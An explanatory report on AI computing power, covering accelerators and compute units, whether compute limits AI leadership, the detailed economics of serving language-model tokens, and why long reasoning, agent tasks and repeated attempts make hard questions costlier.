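# Computing power as the limit on AI leadership, and the cost of advanced inference

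## What is AI compute, and what would make it the binding constraint?

Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to develop and run artificial intelligence. In practice, it means specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. Developers of advanced AI buy or rent it in very large amounts, and some describe it as the main limit on what they can build and sell. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told prospective investors in 2026 that demand for advanced AI would probably exceed supply and be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic had a reason to put this strongly, since it was explaining at least $518 billion of planned spending. Elly Rostoum, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, goes further and calls compute "the binding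 constraint on frontier capability", meaning the capability of the most advanced models of the day.

### Accelerators and the units of compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers (its weights, or parameters) and a procedure for combining them with an input. Language models read and write in tokens, each a word or piece of a word. To produce a token, the model turns the text so far into numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products, and repeats this through many layers. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition on big tables of numbers. Accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, are chips built for that arithmetic.

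The usual yardstick for AI compute is Nvidia's H100, a chip with 80 billion transistors and core circuits specialised for multiplying tables of numbers and summing the results (Nvidia, 2022). Its speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. It can reach about 989 trillion operations a second with 16 bits per number, and 1,979 trillion with 8 bits. (Nvidia's datasheet lists figures twice as high, which hold only when the chip can skip weights that are zero.) The chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. A model with 100 billion weights at 8 bits each fills 100 gigabytes, so even a mid-sized model has to be spread over more than one chip. The H100 reads its memory at up to 3.35 terabytes a second, and this rate often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model is generating text. Nvidia lists the chip's maximum power draw as 700 watts.

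Compute can be measured as an amount of work or as a speed. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for estimating FLOP from a model's size. Processing one token takes about 2N FLOP for a model with N weights, one multiplication and one addition per weight. Training also requires working out how to adjust every weight, which adds another 4N, for a total of about 6N FLOP per token. The rule leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text.

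Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One H100 running at a quarter of its 16-bit peak would need nearly 770 years to do this, and 10,000 of them would need four weeks. A quarter of the peak is realistic. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu of the research group Epoch AI assume 15% to 35% for the main phase of training on a chip closely related to the H100, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

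FLOP are a suitable measure for a single job, but a company's whole fleet may mix several makes of chip, so analysts measure it in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's later GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e and Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.66. The ratio leaves out memory, so two fleets with the same H100e can differ in how well they serve a particular model.

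Companies often disclose only their electrical power capacity, in gigawatts. Converting that to a number of chips means counting more than an H100's own 700 watts. Including its share of the server's power brings the figure to 1,275 watts, and including other computing equipment in the building brings it to about 1,453, before any cooling. By Epoch AI's numbers, a gigawatt of installed H100s provides about 690,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and a gigawatt of GB200s about 1.2 million. Gigawatts therefore understate growth in computing power when newer chips replace or join older ones. OpenAI roughly tripled its power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, while its estimated H100e quadrupled each year.

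### Experiments, training runs and customers

AI developers use compute for research, final training runs, and inference. Research includes testing ideas (usually at reduced scale), generating synthetic training data, and building models that are never released. A final training run produces the model that the company releases. Inference means running a finished model to produce output for customers or the company's own staff.

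The final training run is a small part of the cost of building a model, though popular accounts tend to treat it as the whole cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on compute for research and development with what the final runs of their released models would have cost. The final runs came to 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI, and to 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The estimates have wide margins of error and measure dollars, not FLOP. The gap in FLOP is probably narrower, because experiments waste more chip time than final runs do through failed jobs and waiting.

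A developer pays for a training run once, however many people use the model, but pays for inference at every use. By the rule of thumb above, training takes 6N operations per token and inference takes 2N, so the total compute used for inference matches that of the final training run when the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. The model in the example, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would reach that point at 30 trillion. Whether a model gets there depends on how much people use it.

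The balance between R&D and inference varies among AI companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads". A chip that is serving customers is not available for experiments, but a company short of chips for one purpose can take them from another.

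### What "binding" means

An input is the binding constraint when adding more of it would raise output much more than adding more of any other input. Suppose a developer has 100 researchers, each of whom can design and analyse one large experiment a month, and each experiment uses 1,000 accelerators for the whole month. With 50,000 accelerators, the developer can run 50 experiments a month. Hiring another 50 researchers would not change that, but adding 10,000 accelerators would raise the number to 60. With 200,000 accelerators, the developer could run only 100 experiments a month, because it has only 100 researchers. Half the accelerators would sit idle, and adding more would not raise output.

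Real research is more flexible than this. People who lack chips can run smaller experiments, or think harder about which ones to run. Estimates of how far one input can replace the other vary widely. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found that two versions of the same model gave results in opposite directions. Compute can also be the binding constraint in one use and ample in another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experimental, training and inference compute as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside human labour and data.

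A shortage of compute can be hard to distinguish from a shortage of money. A developer that cannot afford chips available at the going price is short of money. It is short of compute in the strict sense only when it cannot get the chips in time at any reasonable price. SMM's market report *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* describes something like this in China in September 2026. A would-be renter offered 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server for three months, well above the 87,000 yuan then quoted near Shanghai, and found nothing to rent. The limit also differs between a single developer and the whole industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-supplied developers together used under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Any one of them could still grow by outbidding other users, but the industry as a whole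 could not expand this way.

If compute is the binding constraint, rental prices should rise even for old chips, suppliers should ration, and output should increase when new chips arrive. If it is not, rental prices should fall as chips age, some machines should sit idle, and developers with few chips should keep up with those that have many.

Prices and rationing in 2026 suggest a shortage of compute. Rents for Nvidia's H200 rose 160% between January and the autumn, and those for the older H100 rose 35%, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive, although chips normally lose value every year. In China, a leading AI application made free users who hit their limit wait a week and stopped taking new subscribers, according to SMM's *H100 highest price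 in the Yangtze River Delta rises again*. Anthropic reports that demand has consistently exceeded its compute. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That rise is consistent with customers competing for capacity that Anthropic had ordered 12 to 18 months before, but better models and more efficient software would also raise the ratio.

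All of this concerns selling AI, above all inference. It is much less certain whether compute also limits the research that produces better models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says the extent of that limit "is not publicly established". *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews in which researchers discussed what might hold back the automation of their own work. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in 5. One participant thought the "massive binding constraint" at present was human time.

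### Three claims in one

To say that compute is the limit on AI can mean at least three things:

- Access to efficient accelerators decides which developer, or which country, leads.
- Hard questions cost disproportionately more to answer than easy ones.
- The present kind of hardware may not go on improving fast enough.

Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false, but people often use evidence for one to argue for another. If a hard mathematical problem costs ten thousand times as much to answer as a simple request, but every serious developer can rent the computing power it needs, the expense falls on all of them and gives none of them a lead. If chips keep improving at their old pace, access could matter even more, because whoever gets each new generation first gains a bigger advantage. If chip progress stopped, the lead might go to the developer that already has the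 most chips, or to the one with the best ideas for using an ordinary number of them.

### Where the idea came from

The claim about leadership grew out of an older, more modest claim that AI improves as researchers use more compute. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) gave the older claim its first widely known numbers. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold increase. Most of the growth came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and from their employers' willingness to pay for them. Growth has since slowed, with Epoch AI estimating that compute for the largest language models has more recently increased four- to fivefold a year, compared with about tenfold in the OpenAI analysis.

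In the same analysis, OpenAI also listed important results that had needed little compute. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By OpenAI's count, the transformer used about one nine-hundredth as much compute as another translation system on the main list.

A year later, the computer scientist Rich Sutton drew on this trend in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Using examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he argued that building human knowledge into programs works well for a while, but that search and learning eventually do better because they are general methods that can use ever more computation. His argument rests on computation getting cheaper for everybody, so it is about which methods win, not whether the laboratory with the most chips beats its rivals.

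The 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues made the relation quantitative. They trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. With compute C as the only limit, the loss followed a power law:

L(C) ∝ C^(−0.05)

Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4%, and multiplying it by ten lowers it by about 11%. The gains were small but very regular, and a company needed that regularity before it could commit large sums to the next run. Later retellings often omit the law's condition that performance improved with model size, data or compute only "when not bottlenecked by the other two". A developer that added chips without more data would therefore soon see the returns shrink. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of the theory, regards such laws as local fits to experiments, because different set-ups give different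 slopes.

Better algorithms, meanwhile, were reducing the compute needed for a given result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Such gains are weaker evidence against compute as the limit than they first appear, because researchers have to test a new algorithm before they can trust it, and the tests run on the same scarce chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) set out to measure this dependence.

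## What does it cost to produce one token?

The number of tokens a stock of accelerators can produce depends on how much chip time each token takes. For the same model on the same chip, that time can vary more than a hundredfold, mostly because of how many people the chip serves at once.

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights and is dense, meaning it uses all of them for every token. At 8 bits per weight, it fills 70 gigabytes and just fits on one H100, a chip that reads 3.35 terabytes from memory and performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Suppose also that the chip rents for $2 an hour. Meta's Llama 3 70B is this size and its weights are public, so both theoretical estimates and measurements are available to check the calculations.

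### Prefill and decode

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. All the tokens already exist, so the chip can fetch a block of weights from memory and apply it to every token before fetching the next block. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token is part of the input for the next. The chip therefore has to read all 70 gigabytes of weights again for each new token.

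Whether memory or arithmetic holds a job up depends on its arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads. A chip can fetch the next block while it multiplies with the current one, so the slower of the two activities sets the pace:

time per step = max(bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth, FLOP ÷ peak speed)

Engineers call this the roofline model, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) uses it to compare chips of every kind. An H100 can perform about 590 operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it needs to read one byte from memory. If a workload performs fewer operations than that per byte, memory bandwidth limits its speed. If it performs more, the limit is how fast the chip can do arithmetic.

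Prefill for a 2,000-token prompt is limited by computing speed rather than memory bandwidth. It requires 2 FLOP per weight per token, or 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in all, which would take 141 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. Reading the weights once takes only 21 milliseconds. No chip sustains its peak speed, but Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, expects prefill to reach at least half of it. At half, the prompt takes 0.28 seconds to process, and input costs about 8 cents per million tokens.

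Decode for a single user is the other extreme. Each token needs 140 billion operations, which the chip could finish in 0.07 milliseconds, but reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds. The user gets about 48 tokens a second. An hour yields about 172,000 tokens for $2, or $11.60 per million, and the arithmetic circuits are busy about 0.3% of the time. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, attribute the mismatch to inference GPUs and TPUs having begun as scaled-down training systems, since training resembles prefill much more than decode.

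### Sharing the weights

The remedy is to serve many users together. Once a block of weights has reached the arithmetic circuits, the chip can use it to advance every conversation in the batch by one token. Each additional user brings another two operations per byte and, so far, no additional reading. The batch can grow until arithmetic takes as long as reading. Erdil's formula for this critical batch size is

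b* = p × C ÷ (2 × B)

where p is the number of bytes per weight, C the chip's peak speed and B its memory bandwidth. For the H100 at 8 bits it comes to 295. The size of the model has dropped out of the formula, so the answer would be the same for a dense model of 7 billion weights or 700 billion. With about 300 users the chip would still give each of them 48 tokens a second, and the cost would fall to about 4 cents per million tokens. A still larger batch would slow everybody down without saving anything.

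### The KV cache

No operator gets 4 cents from this model on one H100, because users bring their conversations with them. To write a new token, the model has to relate it to every earlier one. It does this through two sets of numbers, keys and values, which it computes for each token at each layer. The chip stores them in the KV cache so that it need not work them out again at every step. For a model built like Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers and 8 sets of keys and values per layer, each 128 numbers long, one token of context takes

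2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 1 byte = 163,840 bytes

or about 164 kilobytes. The weights leave 10 of the H100's 80 gigabytes free, which is enough for about 61,000 tokens of context for all users together. A batch of 300 would have to make do with 200 tokens each, roughly 150 words for question and answer combined. If each conversation runs to 2,000 tokens, the chip can hold 30 of them and the cost is $0.44 per million. At 8,000 tokens it can hold 7, and the cost rises to $1.88.

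Even these figures overstate the memory available for the cache a little, because the serving software also needs memory for intermediate results and for its own use. In their paper on *Frontier*, a simulator of inference systems, Feng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that subtracting the weights from total memory overstated the room for the cache by 8% for one small model and by 27% for another.

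Model designers have already made the cache much smaller. In Llama 3 70B, groups of eight attention heads (the units that compare a token with earlier ones) share one set of keys and values. Patel and Singh calculate that a 128,000-token conversation at 16 bits takes 42.9 gigabytes with this arrangement. The same conversation would take 618 gigabytes in GPT-3, an older model in which every head keeps its own set. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, goes further and stores a compressed summary from which the model can recover keys and values, though this requires extra arithmetic. But even at 8 bits, one 128,000-token conversation with the example model needs about 21 gigabytes, twice the H100's free memory.

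### Why faster tokens cost more

The cache has to travel from memory to the arithmetic circuits at every step, just as the weights do. At $2 an hour, each gigabyte that an H100 reads per token adds about 17 cents to the cost of a million tokens. With b users who each have a context of L tokens, and as long as memory is the bottleneck, the cost per million output tokens is

$0.166 × (70 ÷ b + 0.000164 × L)

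The first term is each user's share of reading the weights, and it shrinks as the batch grows. The second is the user's own cache, which nobody else can use, so a larger batch does nothing for it. At 2,000 tokens of context it comes to about 5 cents. At 100,000 it is about $2.70. Erdil does the same sum for Mistral Large 2, a French model with a cache of about 360 kilobytes per token, and gets $6.06 per million at that length. (Long answers lengthen the context too, which is part of the reason why hard questions cost more.)

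The formula leaves out the number of chips because two chips rent for twice as much and read twice as fast, so in theory the cost of reading a gigabyte stays the same. But a second H100 raises the spare memory from 10 gigabytes to 90, which is enough for 274 conversations of 2,000 tokens instead of 30. The cost per million tokens then falls from 44 cents to about 10. Operators therefore spread models over several chips even when one chip could hold them.

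They then have to choose how many users to serve at once. The figures below are for the example model on four H100s, with 2,000 tokens of context per user, and don't yet account for communication between the chips.

| Users served at once | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 185 | $1.51 |
| 64 | 147 | $0.24 |
| 256 | 87 | $0.10 |
| 700 | 45 | $0.07 |

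Each additional user lowers the cost per token but slows the service for everyone else. Cutting the number of users from 700 to 8 gives each remaining user four times the speed, at about twenty times the cost per token.

Adding chips leaves each one with less to read, but beyond some point it stops helping, so it doesn't free an operator from the choice. Erdil's main contribution is to explain why. When several chips share a model, each computes part of every result, and they must combine the parts before starting the next calculation. A standard model does this about four times per layer, so an 80-layer model needs about 320 exchanges per token. On Nvidia's hardware, each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds to start, however little data it carries, and launching the calculation takes another 4 microseconds. Together these delays add about 3.5 milliseconds per token. For the eight users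 in the table, that cuts the speed from 185 tokens a second to about 110. Even with infinitely fast memory, the model would stay under 290. The delays also grow with the number of chips. Erdil puts the highest possible speed for the 70-billion-parameter model at 152 tokens a second, on 24 H100s, without the drafting technique described below.

The usual statement that memory bandwidth limits decode therefore holds for cheap service and for long contexts. For the fastest service on short contexts, communication delay between chips matters more, and Erdil estimates that doubling memory bandwidth alone would cut the time per token by at most 20%. Ma and Patterson likewise argue that inference needs networks designed for short delays, whereas the builders of training systems have mostly aimed to move large amounts of data.

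The best point on this curve for an operator depends on how much customers will pay for speed. Erdil assumed that the value of a token rises with a power of the speed, and found that an exponent of about 3 fitted the services on the market. With an exponent of 3, customers value a token eight times as much if it comes twice as fast. With an exponent near 3, the best arrangement for the 70-billion-parameter model was seven H100s serving 136 requests at once, at 107 tokens a second each, for $0.27 per million tokens. That cost includes drafting but not prefill.

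Measurements show the same trade-off at higher costs. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar* reports benchmark results for a later version of the model at 8 bits, with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. On H100s, a million tokens cost $0.22 at 53 tokens a second per user, $0.42 at 72 and $1.07 at 91. Making output 1.7 times faster therefore made each token almost five times as expensive. These amounts are not directly comparable with Erdil's, because they spread the cost over both input and output tokens and use $1.17 per chip-hour, which is what a very large cloud company pays to own and run an H100. At $2 an hour, and with the whole cost assigned to output tokens, the $0.22 figure becomes about $0.76. Prefill explains part of the gap between this and Erdil's $0.27, and less-than-ideal software probably explains the rest.

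Comparing the H200 with the H100 helps show the role of memory, because the H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory and the same arithmetic speed. SemiAnalysis found that the H200 served the model at 97 tokens a second for $0.27 per million tokens, about a quarter of the H100's cost at 91 tokens a second. The H200 costs its owner only 4% more per hour than the H100.

### Models that use only some of their weights

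Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the largest part of each layer is split into separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion for any one token. It therefore does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense 13-billion-parameter model, but all 46.7 billion weights have to stay in memory because the next token may use any of them.

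What this does to reading depends on the batch. Suppose that a model has 256 experts per layer and sends each token to 8 of them, one in 32. A single user's token touches 3% of the expert weights. Different users' tokens mostly go to different experts, though, and Erdil's formula for the share that a batch of b tokens touches is

1 − (1 − 1/32)^b

With 32 users the share is 64%, and with 100 it is 96%. The chips then read nearly the whole model at every step, while each expert processes tokens for only about three users. To keep the arithmetic circuits fully busy, every expert would need the same 295 tokens as a dense model, which requires a batch of more than 9,000 tokens.

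A mixture-of-experts model is therefore cheap to run only for an operator with many chips and many customers. The design does make the work easier to spread, because the operator can put different experts on different chips and send each token only to the chips it needs. This takes much less communication than splitting every table of weights across all the chips. In Erdil's calculations, the best arrangement for DeepSeek-V3 used 54 H100s and produced 116 tokens a second at $1.10 per million tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with fewer weights, produced 61 tokens a second at $1.31 per million, but needed only eight chips. Ma and Patterson, of Google, count mixture-of-experts models among the trends that make inference harder, because the design saves mainly on training and then puts heavy demands on memory and networks during inference.

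### What software can save

The most direct way to save is to store each number in fewer bits, which engineers call quantization. This reduces the bytes that must be read and leaves more room for the cache. At 4 bits the example model shrinks to 35 gigabytes, and the spare memory on one H100 grows from 10 gigabytes to 45. Erdil compared efficient arrangements for the 70-billion-parameter model at three levels of precision. At 16 bits, 13 chips gave 83 tokens a second at $0.70 per million tokens; at 8 bits, 7 chips gave 99 at $0.37; and at 4 bits, 4 chips gave 122 at $0.23. According to Patel and Singh, established methods quantize weights to 3 or 4 bits with very little loss of accuracy. Intermediate results are harder to quantize because in larger models a few of them are about a hundred times the typical size, and rounding coarsely enough to fit those makes the rest inaccurate.

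A server cannot know in advance how long an answer will be. If it reserves one continuous stretch of memory for the longest answer it allows, most of that stretch stays empty. Paged memory reduces this waste by handing out small blocks as the conversation grows, so at most part of the last block is wasted. *MLSYS·IM* (Reddi, 2026) uses a formula that rounds each conversation up to a whole number of blocks. If the H100 in the example reserves space for 8,000 tokens per conversation but each conversation needs only 2,000, it can admit 7 users instead of 30, and a million tokens cost $1.71 instead of $0.44.

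Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic circuits. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it reads a prompt. If the large model gives a drafted token probability p and the small model gave it q, the system keeps the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token from a corrected distribution. This rule guarantees that the output has exactly the same probability distribution as if the large model had generated every token itself.

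When the large model accepts each drafted token with probability α, a draft of γ tokens yields (1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α) tokens per pass on average. Four drafted tokens at 80% acceptance yield almost three. Erdil estimates that, at a given cost per token, drafting raises the speed of Llama 3 70B by 66% and doubles that of Llama 3.1 405B. The gain should shrink in very large batches, where the arithmetic circuits have no idle time left. The gain is also hard to predict from averages. Feng and colleagues tested a related method on a smaller model in five batches with low acceptance. A standard formula predicted a slowdown in four of them, but the system ran faster.

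Many requests begin with text that the model has already processed, such as a company's standing instructions or the earlier turns of a conversation. With prompt caching, the operator keeps the KV cache for that text so that the model doesn't have to repeat the prefill. For the example model, caching the first 10,000 tokens saves about a second and a half of one H100's time on every request, but the operator has to store 1.6 gigabytes of cache until the customer returns.

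The last main saving comes from running prefill and decode on separate machines. On a shared chip, the 0.28 seconds of prefill for a new 2,000-token prompt would delay every other user by about twelve tokens. The server can reduce this delay by cutting the prompt into pieces and processing one with each decode step. Separate machines remove the delay and let the operator choose chips and batch sizes to suit each phase. The cache then has to cross the network, but for 2,000 tokens it is only 330 megabytes, which takes about 7 milliseconds over the 50-gigabyte-per-second link that Erdil assumes between servers. Feng and colleagues cite throughput improvements of up to 7.4 times, but the gain depends on the mix of requests and on how quickly users expect an answer.

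### From cost to price

All the costs above scale with the chip's rental price, and $2 an hour was low by late 2026. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites data from the firm Silicon Data showing that an H100 rented for just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 in August. The cloud company Nebius raised its rate for customers without a long contract to $4.50 in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At $4.50, serving the single user in the example would cost $26 per million tokens.

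Idle time matters just as much, because a chip that has work for only half the day costs twice as much per token as one that is busy all day. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) surveyed more than 15 public cost calculators and found that over 90% asked only for the model's name and the number of tokens, so they left out idle time.

Artificial Analysis' *Llama 3.3 Instruct 70B* lists the 70-billion-parameter model at a price of $0.66 per million tokens and a speed of 64 tokens a second. At that speed, SemiAnalysis's measurements imply a cost of $0.22 to $0.42 per million tokens on H100s, and $0.10 or less on the newer B200. The price is therefore between one and a half and nine times the cost of the chips, depending mostly on which chips the seller has. The difference has to cover idle hours, staff and profit.

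The same comparison is not possible for the leading models, because their developers do not disclose their size. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at the same rates. At $2 an hour for an H100, $40 per million tokens would pay for 72 milliseconds of the chip's time per token. The example model needs 21 milliseconds when it serves one user on a whole chip, and a small fraction of a millisecond in a good batch. Either the leading models are much larger than 70 billion weights or much of the price is margin, and probably both are true.

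Relative prices follow costs more closely than absolute prices do. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge five times as much for output as for input, in line with Erdil's estimate that chips work three to five times less efficiently in decode than in prefill. Cached input is cheaper still, at $0.40 per million tokens from OpenAI and $0.20 from Anthropic. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store input for 30 minutes and $20 for 12 hours, both more than its normal input price. It also takes 30% off for work that can wait up to two hours and 40% off for work that can wait up to eight, which lets it use chips that would otherwise be idle.

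Both companies also charge extra for speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same model up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price. OpenAI charges double for its fast mode and triple for a faster one called Ultrafast, whose price will rise to six times the standard rate in March 2027. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) promised up to 750 tokens a second from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running on Cerebras chips, which work quite differently from GPUs.

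These surcharges are a poor guide to what the extra speed costs to provide. When Anthropic introduced fast mode early in 2026, it charged six times the standard price for the same 2.5-fold speed-up, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. Newer hardware could explain part of the drop since then. In SemiAnalysis's tests, going from 53 to 91 tokens a second multiplied the cost per token by 4.8 on H100s but only by 1.8 on B200s. Competition from OpenAI's fast mode could also explain it, and the published prices are consistent with both explanations.

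## Why do harder questions cost more to answer?

A hard question costs more than an easy one mainly because the model writes and rereads far more tokens before it reaches an acceptable answer. The model reasons at greater length, an agent rereads a growing record of its work, the operator may have to pay for several attempts, and errors build up over a long task. Each of these can make the cost rise faster than the amount of useful work.

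### Longer reasoning

Most leading models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and they write more of it for harder problems. Each token costs a little more than the one before, because the KV cache that the chip has to reread grows with every token. For the 70-billion-parameter example model, which stores 163,840 bytes per token, the cache reading for an answer of n tokens adds up to about

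163,840 × n² ÷ 2 bytes

Generating a 10,000-token answer requires reading 8 terabytes from the cache. An answer ten times as long requires reading 820 terabytes, about a hundred times as much.

The total cost rises less steeply because each answer also bears a share of the cost of reading the model's weights, and that share grows only in proportion to the answer's length. The figures below assume that 64 users share the chips at $2 per chip-hour and that memory limits the speed.

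| Tokens written | Cache reading | Share of weight reading | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 TB | 1.1 TB | $0.0002 |
| 10,000 | 8 TB | 11 TB | $0.003 |
| 100,000 | 820 TB | 109 TB | $0.15 |

The first tenfold increase in length makes the answer 16 times as expensive, and the next one almost 50 times. Customers who pay a flat price per token are charged only in proportion to length. At $40 per million tokens, they pay $0.40 for 10,000 tokens and $4 for 100,000.

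Model designers have several ways to limit the growth. In a sliding-window layer, the model reads only the last few thousand tokens for each new one. A window of 4,000 in every layer would cut the reading for 100,000 tokens from 820 terabytes to about 64, but the model could no longer read anything older directly, so designers keep full attention in some layers. Full attention in one layer out of four brings the total to about 250 terabytes, which still grows with the square of the length. Sparse attention uses a small index to choose which earlier tokens to read in full. The index must cover every earlier token, so some quadratic growth remains, though much less. Linear attention removes the growth by replacing the growing cache with a fixed-size summary, but the summary loses detail, so designers often combine it with a few full-attention layers.

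### Agents that reread their own work

An agent works in steps. The model writes a command, a program runs it, the result joins the context, and the model takes in the whole context again before it chooses the next command. If each of m steps adds s tokens, the input adds up to

s × m × (m + 1) ÷ 2

If a model rereads the whole record of its work at each step, a task with 100 steps of 2,000 tokens each leaves a record of 200,000 tokens but requires the model to process about 10 million. Doubling the number of steps to 200 quadruples the total to about 40 million.

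Token use by real agents grows at about the same rate. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, calculates how many tokens agents had used when they reached common turn limits. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, agents had used about 473,000 tokens by 50 turns and about 16 million by 250. Five times as many turns took 34 times as many tokens, more than the 25 times the formula gives.

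Prompt caching cuts the input cost of the hundred-step task from $81 to less than $10 at OpenAI's prices, though the chip still has to read the stored cache for every new token.

An operator can also limit the context through compaction. When the context reaches a set length, the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier turns. The total cost then grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, but the summary may omit a detail that matters later.

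### Repeated attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try, it needs 14 tries for an even chance of solving it at least once and 45 for a 90% chance. If its chance per try is 0.5%, it needs 139 and 460 tries. A problem that the model solves a tenth as often therefore costs about ten times as much.

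The formula counts a problem as solved if any try is right, so it describes a real benefit only when there is a way to tell which try is right. Test suites can do this for programs, and proof checkers can do it for theorems. Without such a check, an answer picked at random is still right with probability p. A majority vote helps when the right answer is also the most common one, which is often not the case on problems the model rarely solves.

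Attempts at the same problem also tend to succeed or fail together. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of data from METR, a research organisation that measures which tasks AI agents can complete. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. An average success rate of 50% can mean that the model solves every problem half of the time, or that it always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Ten attempts at each problem would raise the score to 99.9% in the first case and leave it at 50% in the second.

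### Errors over long tasks

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a very simple model of how agents fail. It gives an agent a constant chance of a fatal error for every minute that a human would need for the task. With a half-life of T, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Under Ord's formula, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, as one would expect if a task consists of many small parts and the agent has to get all of them right. The formula roughly fitted METR's 170 tasks. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% chance of success on 59-minute tasks. From this, the formula predicts an 80% chance on 19-minute tasks, while METR estimated an 80% chance on 15-minute tasks.

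The formula implies that cost rises much faster than task length. If the operator starts again from nothing after each failure, a success takes 2^(t/T) attempts on average, and each attempt costs t. Take the cost of one attempt at a one-hour task as one unit. With a half-life of one hour, a success then costs 2 units for a one-hour task, 8 for a two-hour task, 64 for a four-hour task and 2,048 for an eight-hour task. Cheaper tokens reduce all of these costs in the same proportion, whereas a longer half-life lowers the exponent. Doubling the half-life to two hours would cut the cost of the four-hour task from 64 units to 16.

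These costs depend heavily on what happens after an error. The table compares four cases, each with a 50% chance of success on a one-hour task.

| Assumption | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent works to the end, then restarts if it failed | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| The agent notices the error at once and restarts | 1.4 | 4.3 | 21.6 |
| A test checks each hour's work, and the agent repeats only the failed hour | 2 | 4 | 8 |
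| The error rate falls as the task goes on; otherwise as in the top row | 2 | 5.7 | 19.7 |

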